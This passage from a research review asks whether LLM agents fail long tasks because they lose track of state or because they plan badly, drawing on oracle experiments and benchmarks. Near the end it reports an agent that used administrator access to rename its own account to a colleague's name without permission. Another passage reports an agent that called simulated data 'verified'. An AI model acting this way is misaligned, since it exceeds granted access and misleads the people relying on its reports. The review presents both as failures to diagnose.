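The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, plus Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on ListWorld as a check. The Qwen3 models wrote out some reasoning before each action, but their thinking mode was off. The prompts included worked examples that matched the kind of help the models received, because models did worse when the examples looked different from the real turns.

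### Which help worked, and where

Without help, the agents behaved much like the models that kept running totals. Even in settings where almost no run succeeded, more than 60% of the steps were optimal. Most kinds of help raised success in most settings, but no single kind worked best in all three worlds.

In TreeWorld, state information helped most, probably because the search involves a lot of backtracking. In GridWorld, the plan helped, state information made little difference, and pruning hurt performance. In ListWorld, pruning helped most and the plan added little.

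The GridWorld result is weak evidence against the importance of state, because the state oracle mostly repeated what the agent had just read. After each move, the environment reports the agent's new position and remaining moves, and the board doesn't change.

The ListWorld result is more informative. With the state oracle alone, the agent sees the correct list, but the prompt still contains the original list and all past removals. Pruning these raises success further. Self-conditioning on past errors probably doesn't explain the gain, because a single wrong removal already makes a ListWorld run fail. It seems more likely that the outdated material itself reduced success, which is the usual argument for replacing the history with a state record.

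Comparing model sizes took an extra step. Larger models do better at any given difficulty, so they have less room to improve. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore gave larger models longer tasks until every size succeeded about 30% of the time in ListWorld and TreeWorld. In GridWorld they settled for about 75%, because the larger models never did as badly as 30%. They then averaged over the three worlds and over the other kinds of help:

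| Help | Effect by model size |
|---|---|
| Plan | About the same at every size |
| State | Larger gains for larger models |
| Pruning | Helped the 4B and 8B models, hurt the 14B and 32B models |

In ListWorld, pruning helped every Qwen3 and Gemma model, and only GPT-4o showed signs of doing worse. The harm to the 14B and 32B models must therefore come from the other two worlds. The belief-state argument doesn't easily explain this harm, because it holds that an accurate summary makes the history unnecessary. The larger models apparently used something in the history that the summary left out, possibly their own earlier reasoning. An agent that has worked out a route around the holes can reread it on the next turn, but if the harness deletes it, the agent has to plan again from its new position.

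The state result seems to conflict with the size claim. If a good state record could stand in for a larger model, small models should gain the most from it, but they gained the least. The levelling makes this hard to interpret because the larger models worked on longer tasks, which have more state to lose. Their extra gain could therefore come from task length rather than model size. Testing every size on tasks of the same length would remove this problem but bring back the one that the levelling was meant to solve. Averaging over the other kinds of help is also a weakness, for the reason shown in the invented table.

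Rakhsha and colleagues also note that the worlds are simple, that no single prompt is likely to suit every model, and that an oracle can help only if the model follows its instructions. The models are now old. The biggest gap is probably that the main results leave out thinking mode. Models did worse with it on in preliminary runs because they hit their token limits, but thinking greatly improved execution in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues. The size pattern might look quite different in current agents that think before they act.

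### A perfect next step gives away the state

The plan oracle's steady gains across model sizes seem to favour planning as the bottleneck. The main objection is that the oracle's hint contains information about the state as well as the next step, because the oracle recovers the true state from the history and then works out the best next step from it.

In the Lisbon job, the hint "buy Carla a seat for at most $420" reveals the running total. Even "buy Carla's seat next" reveals that Ana and Ben already have theirs. An agent that follows such hints doesn't have to plan or track the job's state. The gain from the plan oracle therefore probably overstates what better planning alone would achieve, and a comparison between the two oracles is biased towards planning.

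How much this matters depends on the wording of the hint. If a ListWorld hint had named the position to remove, the agent could have solved the task by copying it. The plan oracle helped little in ListWorld, so the hint presumably named the element and left the agent to find its position, which requires knowing the current list.

State summaries can also include part of the plan. The table of the Lisbon task state had a row headed "To do", which is a short plan. In TreeWorld, an up-to-date summary that marks the nodes whose children are still unknown shows the agent where it could usefully look next, and choosing among those nodes is most of the search.

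To separate the two, an experimenter could have the planner work from what the agent believes. Before each action, the agent would fill in a fixed form describing the state. A program would then compute the best next step from that form, mistakes included. If the agent reported that it had spent $300, the program would recommend a seat for up to $600, even though the true limit is $420. The experiment would have four conditions:

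| | Agent chooses the step | Program chooses the step |
|---|---|---|
| From the agent's own report | Baseline | Better planning alone |
| From the true state | Better state alone | Both |

The usual plan oracle belongs in the bottom-right cell because it chooses the step from the true state. The difference between that cell and the one above it would show how much of the oracle's gain came from state information. The agent would have to fill in the form in all four conditions, since writing the state down may help by itself.

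It takes less work to give the agent the whole plan at the start and no updates. The agent then has to track its own progress. This works only if the outcome of each step is predictable enough for the plan to remain valid. Whoever wrote the plan may also have used facts that the agent would have had to discover.

### State reports in Sokoban

*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses forms of this kind for a different purpose. Its agents pair a planner model, which sets subgoals, with an actor model, which chooses the moves. Both models fill in the same short form from the same picture of the game, and a program checks the two forms for contradictions. In Sokoban, the form records the number of boxes, targets and boxes on targets, and what lies on each of the four squares next to the player. In MiniGrid, a set of small worlds with keys and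 doors, it records the visible keys, the state of the doors and the square directly ahead.

A GPT-5.6-sol planner and a GPT-5.6-terra actor attempted 200 Sokoban and 150 MiniGrid levels eight times each and succeeded 47.2% of the time. When the researchers supplied correct reports taken from the game, the success rate rose to 84.1%, and the share of handovers at which the two models contradicted each other fell from 61.9% to 7.3%.

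They also tested whether any extra text would have helped as much as the reports, and found that the content mattered. They froze the game at one moment, kept the subgoal fixed and changed only the added information. Claude Opus 5 supplied the relevant facts. When the subgoal was impossible, GPT-5.6-sol as actor correctly handed control back 0.4% of the time without help and 94.5% of the time with the relevant facts, compared with 0.1% with a form containing random entries and 0.4% with irrelevant text. When the subgoal was possible, the relevant facts raised the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's first moves that made progress from 32.2% to 80.9%, while the two controls again had little effect.

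These effects are large, but most of what looks like a state bottleneck in this experiment was probably difficulty in reading images. The forms cover only what is on the screen at that moment, so a model that fills one in wrongly has misread the picture, and its errors don't show that agents lose track of state over time. When Li and colleagues replaced the picture with a text description, which gives the agent no new facts about the board, the same pair of models succeeded 78.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% they reached with pictures and correct reports.

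Describing the board in text helped only some models. When Qwen3.6-27B was both planner and actor, its success rate rose from 12.9% to 63.6%. With a Qwen3-VL-32B planner and an 8B actor, the rate stayed at about 2%. The actor still got almost every form wrong, which suggests that it couldn't read the description properly.

The study also shows why counting errors in failed runs is a poor substitute for intervening: an error can appear in most failures simply because it appears in most runs. The planner and actor contradicted each other at least once in 85% of the failed runs that the researchers analysed, but they also did so in 83% of the runs, successful or not, in which the actor followed every subgoal.

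The reports can also be repaired without supplying correct information. When Li and colleagues told the two models which entries they disagreed on, but not which model was right, and let them look again, the same GPT pair's success on MiniGrid rose from 38.6% to 54.4%. The models could evidently correct some of their mistakes by checking, so even here it's hard to say whether the repair improved the state record or the reasoning behind it.

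### Correcting one kind of step at a time

*Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) tests a finer repair. A model writes out its plan as if it were running a small program. The prompt describes each subroutine, such as "list the moves possible from this square" or "apply this move", but contains no code for it, so the model has to predict each result. On training problems, a checker finds the first illegal move. An oracle then supplies the right answer for the exact input at which the model went wrong, and the researchers add that answer to the prompt as an example. If the model walks into a wall at square (3,4), for instance, later prompts state which moves are possible from (3,4).

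The oracle is absent when the model takes the test, so this measures what a model can learn from corrections, whereas the agents in LUMINA had help at every turn. With corrections from 60 training problems, DeepSeek-V3 changed as follows:

| Task | Legal plans | Plans that reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 8×8 grid with two rooms | 40% → 89% | 33% → 89% |
| 10×10 maze | 20% → 40% | 16% → 21% |
| Sokoban layout without boxes | 21% → 63% | 17% → 49% |
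| Sokoban with one box | 19% → 46% | 13% → 20% |
| BlocksWorld (stacking blocks) | 50% → 68% | 48% → 66% |

On the simple grid, the model lacked little besides knowledge of which moves were possible, since every legal plan reached the goal. In the maze and in Sokoban with a box, about half or more of the legal plans still failed. Knowing which moves are possible is therefore different from knowing where they lead, which fits the two abilities Huang and colleagues found in planning questions.

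Adding one box to the same Sokoban layout cut success from 49% to 20%. Kumar and Cohen attribute this to the difficulty of tracking several objects. But another box also makes planning harder, because a player who pushes it into a corner can't get it out again. Except in BlocksWorld, the corrections could cover legal moves that wasted time as well as illegal ones, so they taught the model something about good choices along with the rules. Kumar and Cohen accept that the gap between legal and successful plans doesn't identify the source of the failures.

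One comparison in the study used an oracle during the test. The model proposed actions one at a time, and the oracle told it whether each was allowed. This raised success by at most six points on any of the five tasks, and not at all in the maze. With a harness that only rejects illegal actions, the model still has to find a legal action that helps complete the task.

### A repair plan that is also a diagnosis

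Puzzles are useful because a program can compute the right answer. For realistic work, researchers have mostly supplied plans, and the contents of those plans vary a lot.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates technical support for mobile phones. The agent can look up the customer's account, but only the customer, played by another model, can operate the phone. In the oracle-plan condition, the agent receives the complete list of tool calls that solve the problem, including the ones the customer has to make. The agent still has to talk the customer through those calls.

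Without the plan, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the cases and o4-mini solved 42%. Both improved with the plan, and o4-mini improved more. Barres and colleagues suggest that o4-mini is better at using the information. A perfect plan helped o4-mini even though it is a thinking model. We can't draw reliable conclusions about model size from this comparison, because OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model.

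The gain could also reflect what the plan reveals about the phone's state, although Barres and colleagues treat it as a measure of how hard the reasoning is. In their test cases, a program breaks the phone in known ways, such as by switching on airplane mode, and the solution is the list of calls that undo the damage. An agent that reads "switch off airplane mode" therefore learns that airplane mode is on. Because the list of repairs is very nearly a list of hidden faults, the plan oracle is also a state oracle, and the agent can skip the diagnosis.

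In another condition, the agent operates the phone itself. GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher this way and o4-mini 25 points higher. Barres and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of guiding another person. That is surely part of it, but the agent also reads the phone's status directly instead of relying on the customer's reports. Success in this condition still fell as the number of required actions grew, so communication can't be the only problem.

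### Human-written plans for office work

*EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful realistic test of the size claim. It has 1,150 tasks in simulated office software, including email, calendars, personnel records and IT support. Experts needed about nine steps per task on average, and up to 34. A script scores each run by checking the final state of the databases, including whether the agent broke a company rule or changed something it shouldn't have.

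Claude Opus 4.5 did best in the original tests, with 37.4%. Newer models do better but are far from perfect. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 51% on a version adapted by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. *Learning by Doing* (November 2026) reports a best score of 52.8% for an unaided teacher model. It also reports that corrections to the benchmark raised scores by 3.6 to 5.5 points, so the older scores are probably a little too low.

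Human experts wrote a step-by-step plan for every task. Malay and colleagues gave these plans to models in the three hardest areas: customer service, IT support and personnel. In a separate condition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the plans. Averaging the three areas equally gives these success rates:

| Model carrying out the task | No separate plan | Plan by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Human plan |
|---|---|---|---|
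| Qwen3-4B | 5.5% | 16.2% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.6% | 14.9% | 29.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.2% | 18.3% | 35.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 26.7% | 48.5% |

With a human plan, the 4-billion-parameter model easily beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 working without one. It did slightly better than Qwen3-30B with the same plans and came close to the far larger Kimi K2. Malay and colleagues suggest that smaller models may follow instructions more literally, while larger ones are more likely to depart from a plan.

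Sonnet benefited just as much, however. The human plans added between 23 and 30 points for every model, and plans in the toy worlds had also helped models of different sizes about equally. Sonnet's lead over Qwen3-4B was 13 points without a plan and 16 points with one. These results support the claim that a small model with an excellent plan can beat a larger model without one, but they don't show that a plan makes the two equal. When Sonnet wrote the plans, Qwen3-4B scored slightly lower than Sonnet did with no separate plan.

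Malay and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is planning rather than tool use. The evidence for large gains from plans is strong, but besides ordering the steps, the human plans explain which company rules apply and why. In one example task, the agent had to attach a help article to a customer's case and email the customer. The rules require the label "suggested" for an article found by automated search, but the agent used "resolution". It also failed to send the email, because finding the address meant following a chain from the case to the contact to the user account. A good plan for this task would specify the label and the chain of lookups, so some of its benefit would come from reading the rules correctly and knowing where the facts are kept.

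However, these plans are less open to the objection about state than LUMINA's hints are. An expert writes the plan once, before the agent starts, so it can't include which steps the agent has already completed. The agent still has to keep its place, use the right record numbers and notice when a call has failed. Even with a human plan, Sonnet failed slightly more than half the tasks, so errors of this sort could still account for many of the failures.

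In the same benchmark, adding up to 15 irrelevant tools barely affected Sonnet's performance, so choosing among tools doesn't seem to be the difficulty. Letting gpt-oss-120B reason more raised its success rate from 1.1% to 16.3% in customer service and from 0% to 16.3% in personnel, but only from 1.1% to 6.1% in IT support. More reasoning therefore helps a good deal in some areas, even without a better plan or record of the state.

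Splitting a planned task among separate copies of Sonnet worked badly. In customer service, the success rate was 27.4% when one agent followed the plan and 16.2% when several agents shared it. Malay and colleagues attribute this to later steps depending on changes made by earlier ones. If they are right, losing the state between agents can cancel the benefit of a plan, which is the kind of interaction the invented table illustrates.

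The benchmark has no condition that supplies the true state, so it can't measure how many points perfect state would add, either alone or on top of a human plan. *World of Workflows* (2026), another benchmark for office systems, has a setting that could help fill this gap. It can give the agent either the tool's reply alone or the reply with a log of what the agent's action changed in the database. The log matters in systems where one action automatically triggers others that the reply doesn't mention. It still wouldn't be a full state oracle, because the agent would have to combine the logged changes itself.

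## What planning tests and records of failed runs show

Agents in EnterpriseOps-Gym did much better when they were given human-written plans. This fits the view that agents fail because they choose actions badly, which rivals the bottleneck claim that they fail because they lose track of the state. An agent that cancels Ben's old ticket too early, for example, may still know exactly what it has bought and spent. If bad choices are the cause, agents should fail even when they can see the complete state and the result of every action.

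### Attractive first steps that lead nowhere

Wang and colleagues tested this with questions about Freebase, a huge graph in which links connect people, places and works. To answer a question, the agent starts at an item named in the question and follows links until it reaches the answer. The researchers gave it a part of the graph that contained at least one correct route. The agent could see where it was and where each link led, and its moves had no random effects.

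The researchers kept the model the same and changed only how the agent chose its next link. A single-step agent takes the link that scores best at that moment. Beam search keeps the eight best partial routes, ranked by the sum of the same scores. Lookahead simulates two steps before choosing. Their method, FLARE, simulates routes of up to three links, asks a language model to compare whole routes, and uses the results to score the first link. It then takes one step and plans again.

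The researchers also identified traps, which are first links that score near the top but leave the answer much further away or out of reach.

| | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

The different ways of choosing did about equally well when Wang and colleagues forced a correct first link, and all of them failed when the forced link was a trap. Because the researchers set the first link themselves, this is good evidence that the first choice decided the outcome, although the definition of a trap guarantees part of the result. Trap rates don't fully explain accuracy, since beam search chose traps more often than the single-step agent but answered more questions correctly in every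 comparison.

Looking ahead with FLARE raised accuracy for both small and large models. On the question set with the longest gap between start and answer, and with one of the two agent designs, FLARE raised Llama 3.1 8B from 46.9% to 58.1% and GPT-4o from 58.2% to 73.6%. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE nearly matched GPT-4o without FLARE in that test, and beat it in the other five combinations of question set and agent design.

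Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent choosing actions by their immediate scores can miss an arbitrarily large reward. Suppose action A scores higher than action B, but A leads to no reward and B leads to a reward $M$ one step later. The agent picks A and gets nothing, however large $M$ is. A wider beam doesn't help, because the graph can contain more actions like A than the beam can hold. Looking one step ahead solves this example, but an agent that looks $k$ steps ahead can still earn nothing if every reward lies at step $k+1$.

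The proof is sound, but it applies only to agents whose scores ignore the future. A language model can look ahead, as when it writes "if I cancel first, Ben may lose his seat", and most people would call that reasoning. One of the paper's results also suggests that language models can do this. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, an ordinary step-by-step agent succeeded 61.3% of the time and one with FLARE 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without a separate search.

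The tasks are also short. Most questions in one set need one or two links, and those in another typically need two to four. The agent has almost no state to lose, so the study shows that bad choices alone can ruin a task, but not that they do more damage than lost state in tasks where both can happen. With FLARE, the main remaining failures were stopping too early and looping. The looping may well be a tracking problem, since the agent keeps returning to places it has already explored.

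### Whole plans and next actions

A harder test of planning is to write the complete plan before anything has happened. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, compared this with choosing the next one to three actions from the record of a partly completed run, which includes the results of earlier tool calls. A language model judged whether each answer was sound and complete. These are the results for six of the twelve models:

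| Model | Whole plans correct | Next actions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 10.7% | 49.6% |

In the table, the gap between the two columns is very large for the weaker models and only three points for GPT-5. The columns use different tasks, so these gaps are only a rough guide. Sun and colleagues also ran both tests on the same 300 samples and again found a systematic gap between each model's two scores.

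Some of the gap arises because a whole plan offers more chances to make a mistake. The open-weight InternVL3.5-30B predicted one action correctly 60.3% of the time, two actions 35.0% and three actions 21.0%. These results are close to the 36.4% and 22.0% expected for two and three actions if each had an independent 60.3% chance of being right. Gemini 3 Pro scored 86.3% on one action, 83.7% on two and 70.3% on three, somewhat better than the 74.5% and 64.3% that independent errors would produce for two and three actions.

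Writing a whole plan doesn't remove the need to track state either, because the model has to predict what each step changes for the later steps to fit. In the Lisbon job, it has to allow for the cost of Ana's and Ben's seats when it plans Carla's purchase.

Position within a run mattered less than one might expect. GPT-5 chose the next action correctly 77.7% of the time early in a run, 87.3% in the middle and 81.7% late. Qwen3-VL-30B fell from 68.0% early to 55.7% late, and its rate of declaring the task finished too soon rose from 0.7% to 12%. The records came from checked runs, so the models weren't building on their own mistakes. GPT-5, at least, could usually continue a task from a correct record.

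Sun and colleagues then tested whether better plans lead to better results. For 200 tasks from τ²-bench, three models each wrote a plan, received one round of criticism from Gemini 3 Pro and revised the plan.

| Model | Correct plans, before → after | Average reward, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 0.56 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 0.62 → 0.69 |

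The share of correct plans rose by 30 points or more for every model, but the rewards rose by only 0.03 to 0.07. The agents may have failed mostly in carrying out the plans. Or the judge's criteria for a correct plan may have little to do with success in a support call, where much depends on what the customer says and does. Either possibility counts against the view that poor planning causes most failures, at least on these tasks.

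### Searching among 1,665 tools

Agents in large companies may not know in advance which tools exist. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with 327 retail tasks, in which the agent searches a catalogue of 1,665 tools. Each tool takes some kinds of information and returns others, such as a stock level for a given product name and store name. The shortest solution to each task takes five to nine tool calls. The agent has to work out which intermediate facts it needs, and the software doesn't show it a summary of those it has already obtained.

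| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |

Larger models did better within each family, but size doesn't fully explain the scores. Quadrupling Qwen3 from 8 to 32 billion parameters added less than three points, and the leading models are also newer. GPT-5.4 Mini's low score may not reflect its planning, because 52% of its tool calls were invalid. For instance, it called tools it hadn't yet retrieved or supplied the wrong arguments.

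The way models searched does suggest that planning matters. An agent can search forwards, from the facts it has to what it can do with them, or backwards, from the fact it wants to what would produce it. In the Lisbon job, a backward search might start from the cancellation, which requires a ticket number, and look for the tool that supplies it. Llama 3.1 8B made about 17 forward searches for each backward one. Across the ten models, accuracy rose with the share of backward searches (a correlation of 0.80). This is suggestive at most, because there were only ten models and the better ones probably did many other things better too.

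Agents had more trouble with detours. GPT-5.4's accuracy dropped to 11.4% when Liu and colleagues disabled tools so that only the longest route to the answer remained. Giving up too easily doesn't seem to explain the losses from disabled tools. In a separate test, the researchers told agents to keep exploring whenever they tried to finish with a wrong answer, up to five times per task, and most models gained less than five points.

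### Language models against classical planners

None of these tests shows whether a strong model can plan when it has all the facts. Classical planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions from a formal description of a problem, set a demanding standard. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 new problems from eight areas, including stacking blocks, transporting goods and Sokoban. Each model received the starting state, the goal and the exact effects of every action, but no tools. A separate program checked every plan.

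Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. The planners still use far less computation, often needing only seconds on a single processor core.

Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string to test how much the models relied on familiar words. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, while GPT-5 dropped to 152. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognized four of the eight areas from their structure, so it may have recalled useful information about them. In the four areas it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer problems in total than with the original names.

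Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu was uneven. It won by 44 to 23 on Childsnack, where the task is to make and serve sandwiches, and by 45 to 30 on Spanner. It lost by 16 to 31 on Rovers and by 15 to 22 on Sokoban. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats.

Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one from GPT-5 had 1,729. These lengths seem hard to reconcile with the limit of 19 to 31 steps that Guo and colleagues measured, because every action in a plan has to be possible after all the previous ones. Repetition may explain much of the difference. In the block problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the target stacks from scratch, which can waste moves but leaves very little to remember. A model can reduce the state it has to track by choosing a simple plan, which is another reason why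 state tracking and reasoning are hard to separate.

The general claim that language models can't plan is no longer true of the strongest ones. But Corrêa and colleagues supplied everything a planner needs to know, whereas an agent has to find out much of it, such as whether a fare is refundable, whether a cancellation needs a manager's approval or whether a better tool exists. The human plans in EnterpriseOps-Gym contained much of this kind of information. For the strongest models, what looks like bad planning is probably often a lack of information about the situation, or a failure to look for it, more than an inability to search through known options.

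### Hidden drawers and moved objects

Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse when it had to find things out for itself. Wang and Li (2026), in *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents*, tested 15 models on 588 tidying tasks in simulated homes. The models read a description of what was currently visible, but other objects were in closed drawers, behind things or in other rooms. The shortest solutions averaged about 22 actions. Gemini completed 62.7% of tabletop tasks and 42.3% of multi-room tasks, compared with 78.4% and 82.5% for GPT-5.5. In the larger homes, Gemini took fewer steps on average than GPT-5.5, so it may often have stopped before looking everywhere.

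Wang and Li argue that the number of actions is a poor measure of how hard such tasks are. They propose a "task-state horizon" with three parts: how long the agent must remember a fact, how many actions it takes to uncover a hidden fact, and how many relevant facts change during the task. To support this, they correlated success with several measures of how well agents handled state.

The first comparison was between scenes, with results averaged over models. On tabletop tasks, success was higher in scenes where more of the attempted actions were possible (a correlation of 0.69). In the larger homes, it was lower in scenes where agents repeated more actions (−0.71). The length of the shortest solution and the number of subgoals correlated only moderately with success. The second comparison was between models in the same scene. Models that uncovered more hidden facts and got closer to the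 goal tended to succeed more often, with median correlations of 0.56 to 0.74.

This comparison favours the state measures because they describe what happened during the runs, while the length of the shortest solution is fixed before a run begins. A run that is going badly tends to contain repeated and impossible actions whatever the cause, and measuring progress towards the goal is nearly the same as measuring success. The correlations show that good agents behave sensibly, but not that better state tracking would make a bad agent succeed.

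The harness also caused some of the forgetting. At each step, it gave the model only the current view and a list of the last 16 actions, so facts from earlier views did not carry over. If an agent saw a lipstick in a drawer, closed the drawer and worked elsewhere for 20 steps, its prompt would no longer include the lipstick's location. Unlike the agents in *LUMINA*, it got no summary of the state to replace the lost observations.

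Wang and Li did make some changes during the runs, and these are more informative. Moving an object to the wrong place raised the average success rate by 0.9 points on tabletop tasks and lowered it by 1.0 points in the larger homes. Hiding something behind a new obstacle lowered success by 10.4 points on tabletop tasks and 4.4 points in the homes. If outdated beliefs were a major cause of failure, moving objects should have lowered success more. But the averages include seven open-weight models that succeeded on less than 10% of tasks even without these changes, so their scores couldn't fall much. The effect on capable agents could be larger.

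### Where errors enter failed runs

Most evidence about realistic tasks comes from people or models reading the logs of failed runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs in which teams of agents answered questions or wrote software. Copies of Claude read each log in full and filled in a 38-field form, which included where the first harmful error entered the run, what it affected and whether anything in the log contradicted it.

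The errors usually occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of runs, the agent had enough information but made a wrong decision. In 26%, it made something up, such as a fact it had never looked up or a check it had never performed. In 11%, it misread or dropped an observation. By these figures, bad choices caused far more failures than lost information did.

Another field in the same form seems to support the opposite conclusion, because it lists "task and knowledge state" as the first thing the error damaged in 71 of the 95 runs. Supporters of the bottleneck claim could cite this figure, while supporters of the rival view could cite the 42% from the same runs. The category also covers so much (goals, plans, evidence, summaries and memory) that almost any mistake a model makes will fall into it.

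In 68 runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated and still reported the gyms as verified. Loss of state describes that failure poorly, because the agent had written the fact down. The 41 runs in which no agent mentioned the evidence are harder to interpret, since an agent may have overlooked it or seen it and judged it unimportant.

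The annotators also judged whether returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough, and thought it would in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agents would probably have repeated it. This also points towards bad decisions, but nobody reran the agents to check.

The study has other limits. No human checked how reliable the annotations were. All the runs had failed, so they can't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence and still succeed. Many of the runs were also short. The 59 from one system had a median of nine steps, which gives an agent little opportunity to lose track of anything.

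*PlanBench-XL* has the same ambiguity in longer runs. Liu and colleagues examined tool calls that made no progress in failed runs. In 78% of cases, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped. They conclude that agents often have difficulty choosing among known tools and that memory loss alone can't explain this. In 42.5% of cases, a helpful tool turned up again in recent search results after the agent had gone off course, but the agent still often failed to pick it.

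But 74% of the unproductive calls used tools from recent searches. When a helpful tool was available, it came from more than two searches earlier in 45% of cases. An agent that forgets older results would produce this pattern, but so would one that remembers the older tool and wrongly prefers the new one.

Agents can fail even when there is enough space in the context window. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures. In one of them, web agents that succeeded 40–50% of the time on short tasks fell below 10% when the same tasks came after a longer history, even though the relevant information was still in the window. In the logs, agents lost track of the goal and repeated themselves. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business in which a run can exceed 20 million tokens, every model failed badly in some runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues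 list the causes as misread delivery schedules, forgotten orders and loops. By the definitions used for the Lisbon job, a misread schedule is a reasoning error and a forgotten order is a state error, while a loop could be either.

### One failed run with two labels

Failure counts from different studies are hard to compare because researchers define state, reasoning and planning differently. Albayaydh and colleagues count losing track of which constraints a travel plan already satisfies as a planning failure, and losing track of the original goal as a separate problem of long tasks. Under the definitions in the Lisbon example, both could be failures of state management. Planning would therefore look more important in a chart that used their categories than in one that used the Lisbon definitions, even if the agents had behaved identically.

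The same label can also cover failures with different causes. Wang, Wen and colleagues applied the existing label "incorrect verification" to 44 runs and found five kinds of original error among them. Some checkers had approved an invented fact, some had repeated a wrong decision from the same inputs, and some had checked a solution to the wrong task. State records that preserved the user's actual request might help with the last kind, but better records would do little for a checker that reaches the wrong conclusion from correct information.

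Human labellers sometimes blame an agent for a failed run in which no agent wrote the final answer. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the logs of 58 runs from one system and found that a content filter had crashed 26 of them. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that none of the agents had written. The coordinator's call had triggered the filter, but in 21 of the 25 runs the labellers blamed a different agent. The blamed agents may have made real mistakes earlier, and the runs might have failed without the crash. To find out, someone would have to rerun them without the filter.

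A careful reader can defend two different diagnoses of one run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

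This could be a state error, because the agent believed it had asked Alex when it hadn't. Two observations in the log were evidence against this belief, but the agent never corrected it. Given the belief, it was sensible to start waiting for an answer.

It could equally be a bad choice. The agent could have searched the staff directory, but instead it changed an account without permission. It then waited for 81 turns, which would have been a poor plan even if Alex had received the message.

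Reading the log more closely won't decide between these accounts, because both fit everything in it. An experimenter could rerun the agent from the first waiting turn with one added line: "Your message did not go to Alex Turner." If the agent then contacted Alex and finished the job in most reruns, the false belief had kept it stuck. If it kept waiting, correcting the belief was not enough. A second set of reruns could leave the false belief uncorrected and tell the agent to try another approach after five turns without a reply. If each change alone rescued the run, a label that allowed only one cause would be wrong.

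Even a successful rerun would explain only the part of the failure that the experimenter measured. An agent that learned where its message had gone might find the repository and start the server. A test that checked only those two things would count the run as repaired, even though the administrator's account would still be called Alex Turner.

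## Keeping task state outside the conversation history

In the "Alex Turner" run, nothing in the harness corrected the agent's false belief. Several teams have tried to prevent such failures by having the harness keep the task state in a separate record. The record can replace the history in the prompt or appear alongside it. Agents often complete more tasks with a record than without one. But most of these harnesses also add checks, make extra model calls or shorten the prompt, so the gains don't necessarily show that lost state was the problem.

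### One step in SKILL.state

SKILL.state, the system from Badhe and colleagues, removes the history from the prompt entirely. At step $t$ the model receives the fixed instructions $P$, a structured record of the state $\Sigma_t$ and the latest observation $O_t$. It returns some reasoning, a proposed change to the record $\Delta\Sigma_t$ and an action. The harness checks that the change has a valid form and merges it into the record:

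$$\Sigma_{t+1} = \Sigma_t \oplus \Delta\Sigma_t$$

The merge overwrites the entries listed in the change, deletes any set to null and leaves the others alone. The harness then runs the action and discards the reasoning.

One test is a simulated warehouse with 500 shelves. Suppose the latest observation is that a customer has ordered item 12, and the record lists item 12 on shelf 42. The model reasons that it has to ship the item from there, proposes updating the record to show shelf 42 as empty, and issues the shipping command. The next prompt contains the instructions, the updated record and a message that the shipment succeeded, but not the customer's order or the model's reasoning.

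In the published algorithm, the harness updates the record before it runs the action. If the action fails, the record is wrong until the model reads the error message and corrects it. In the Lisbon job, the record could list Carla's seat as bought before the airline replies.

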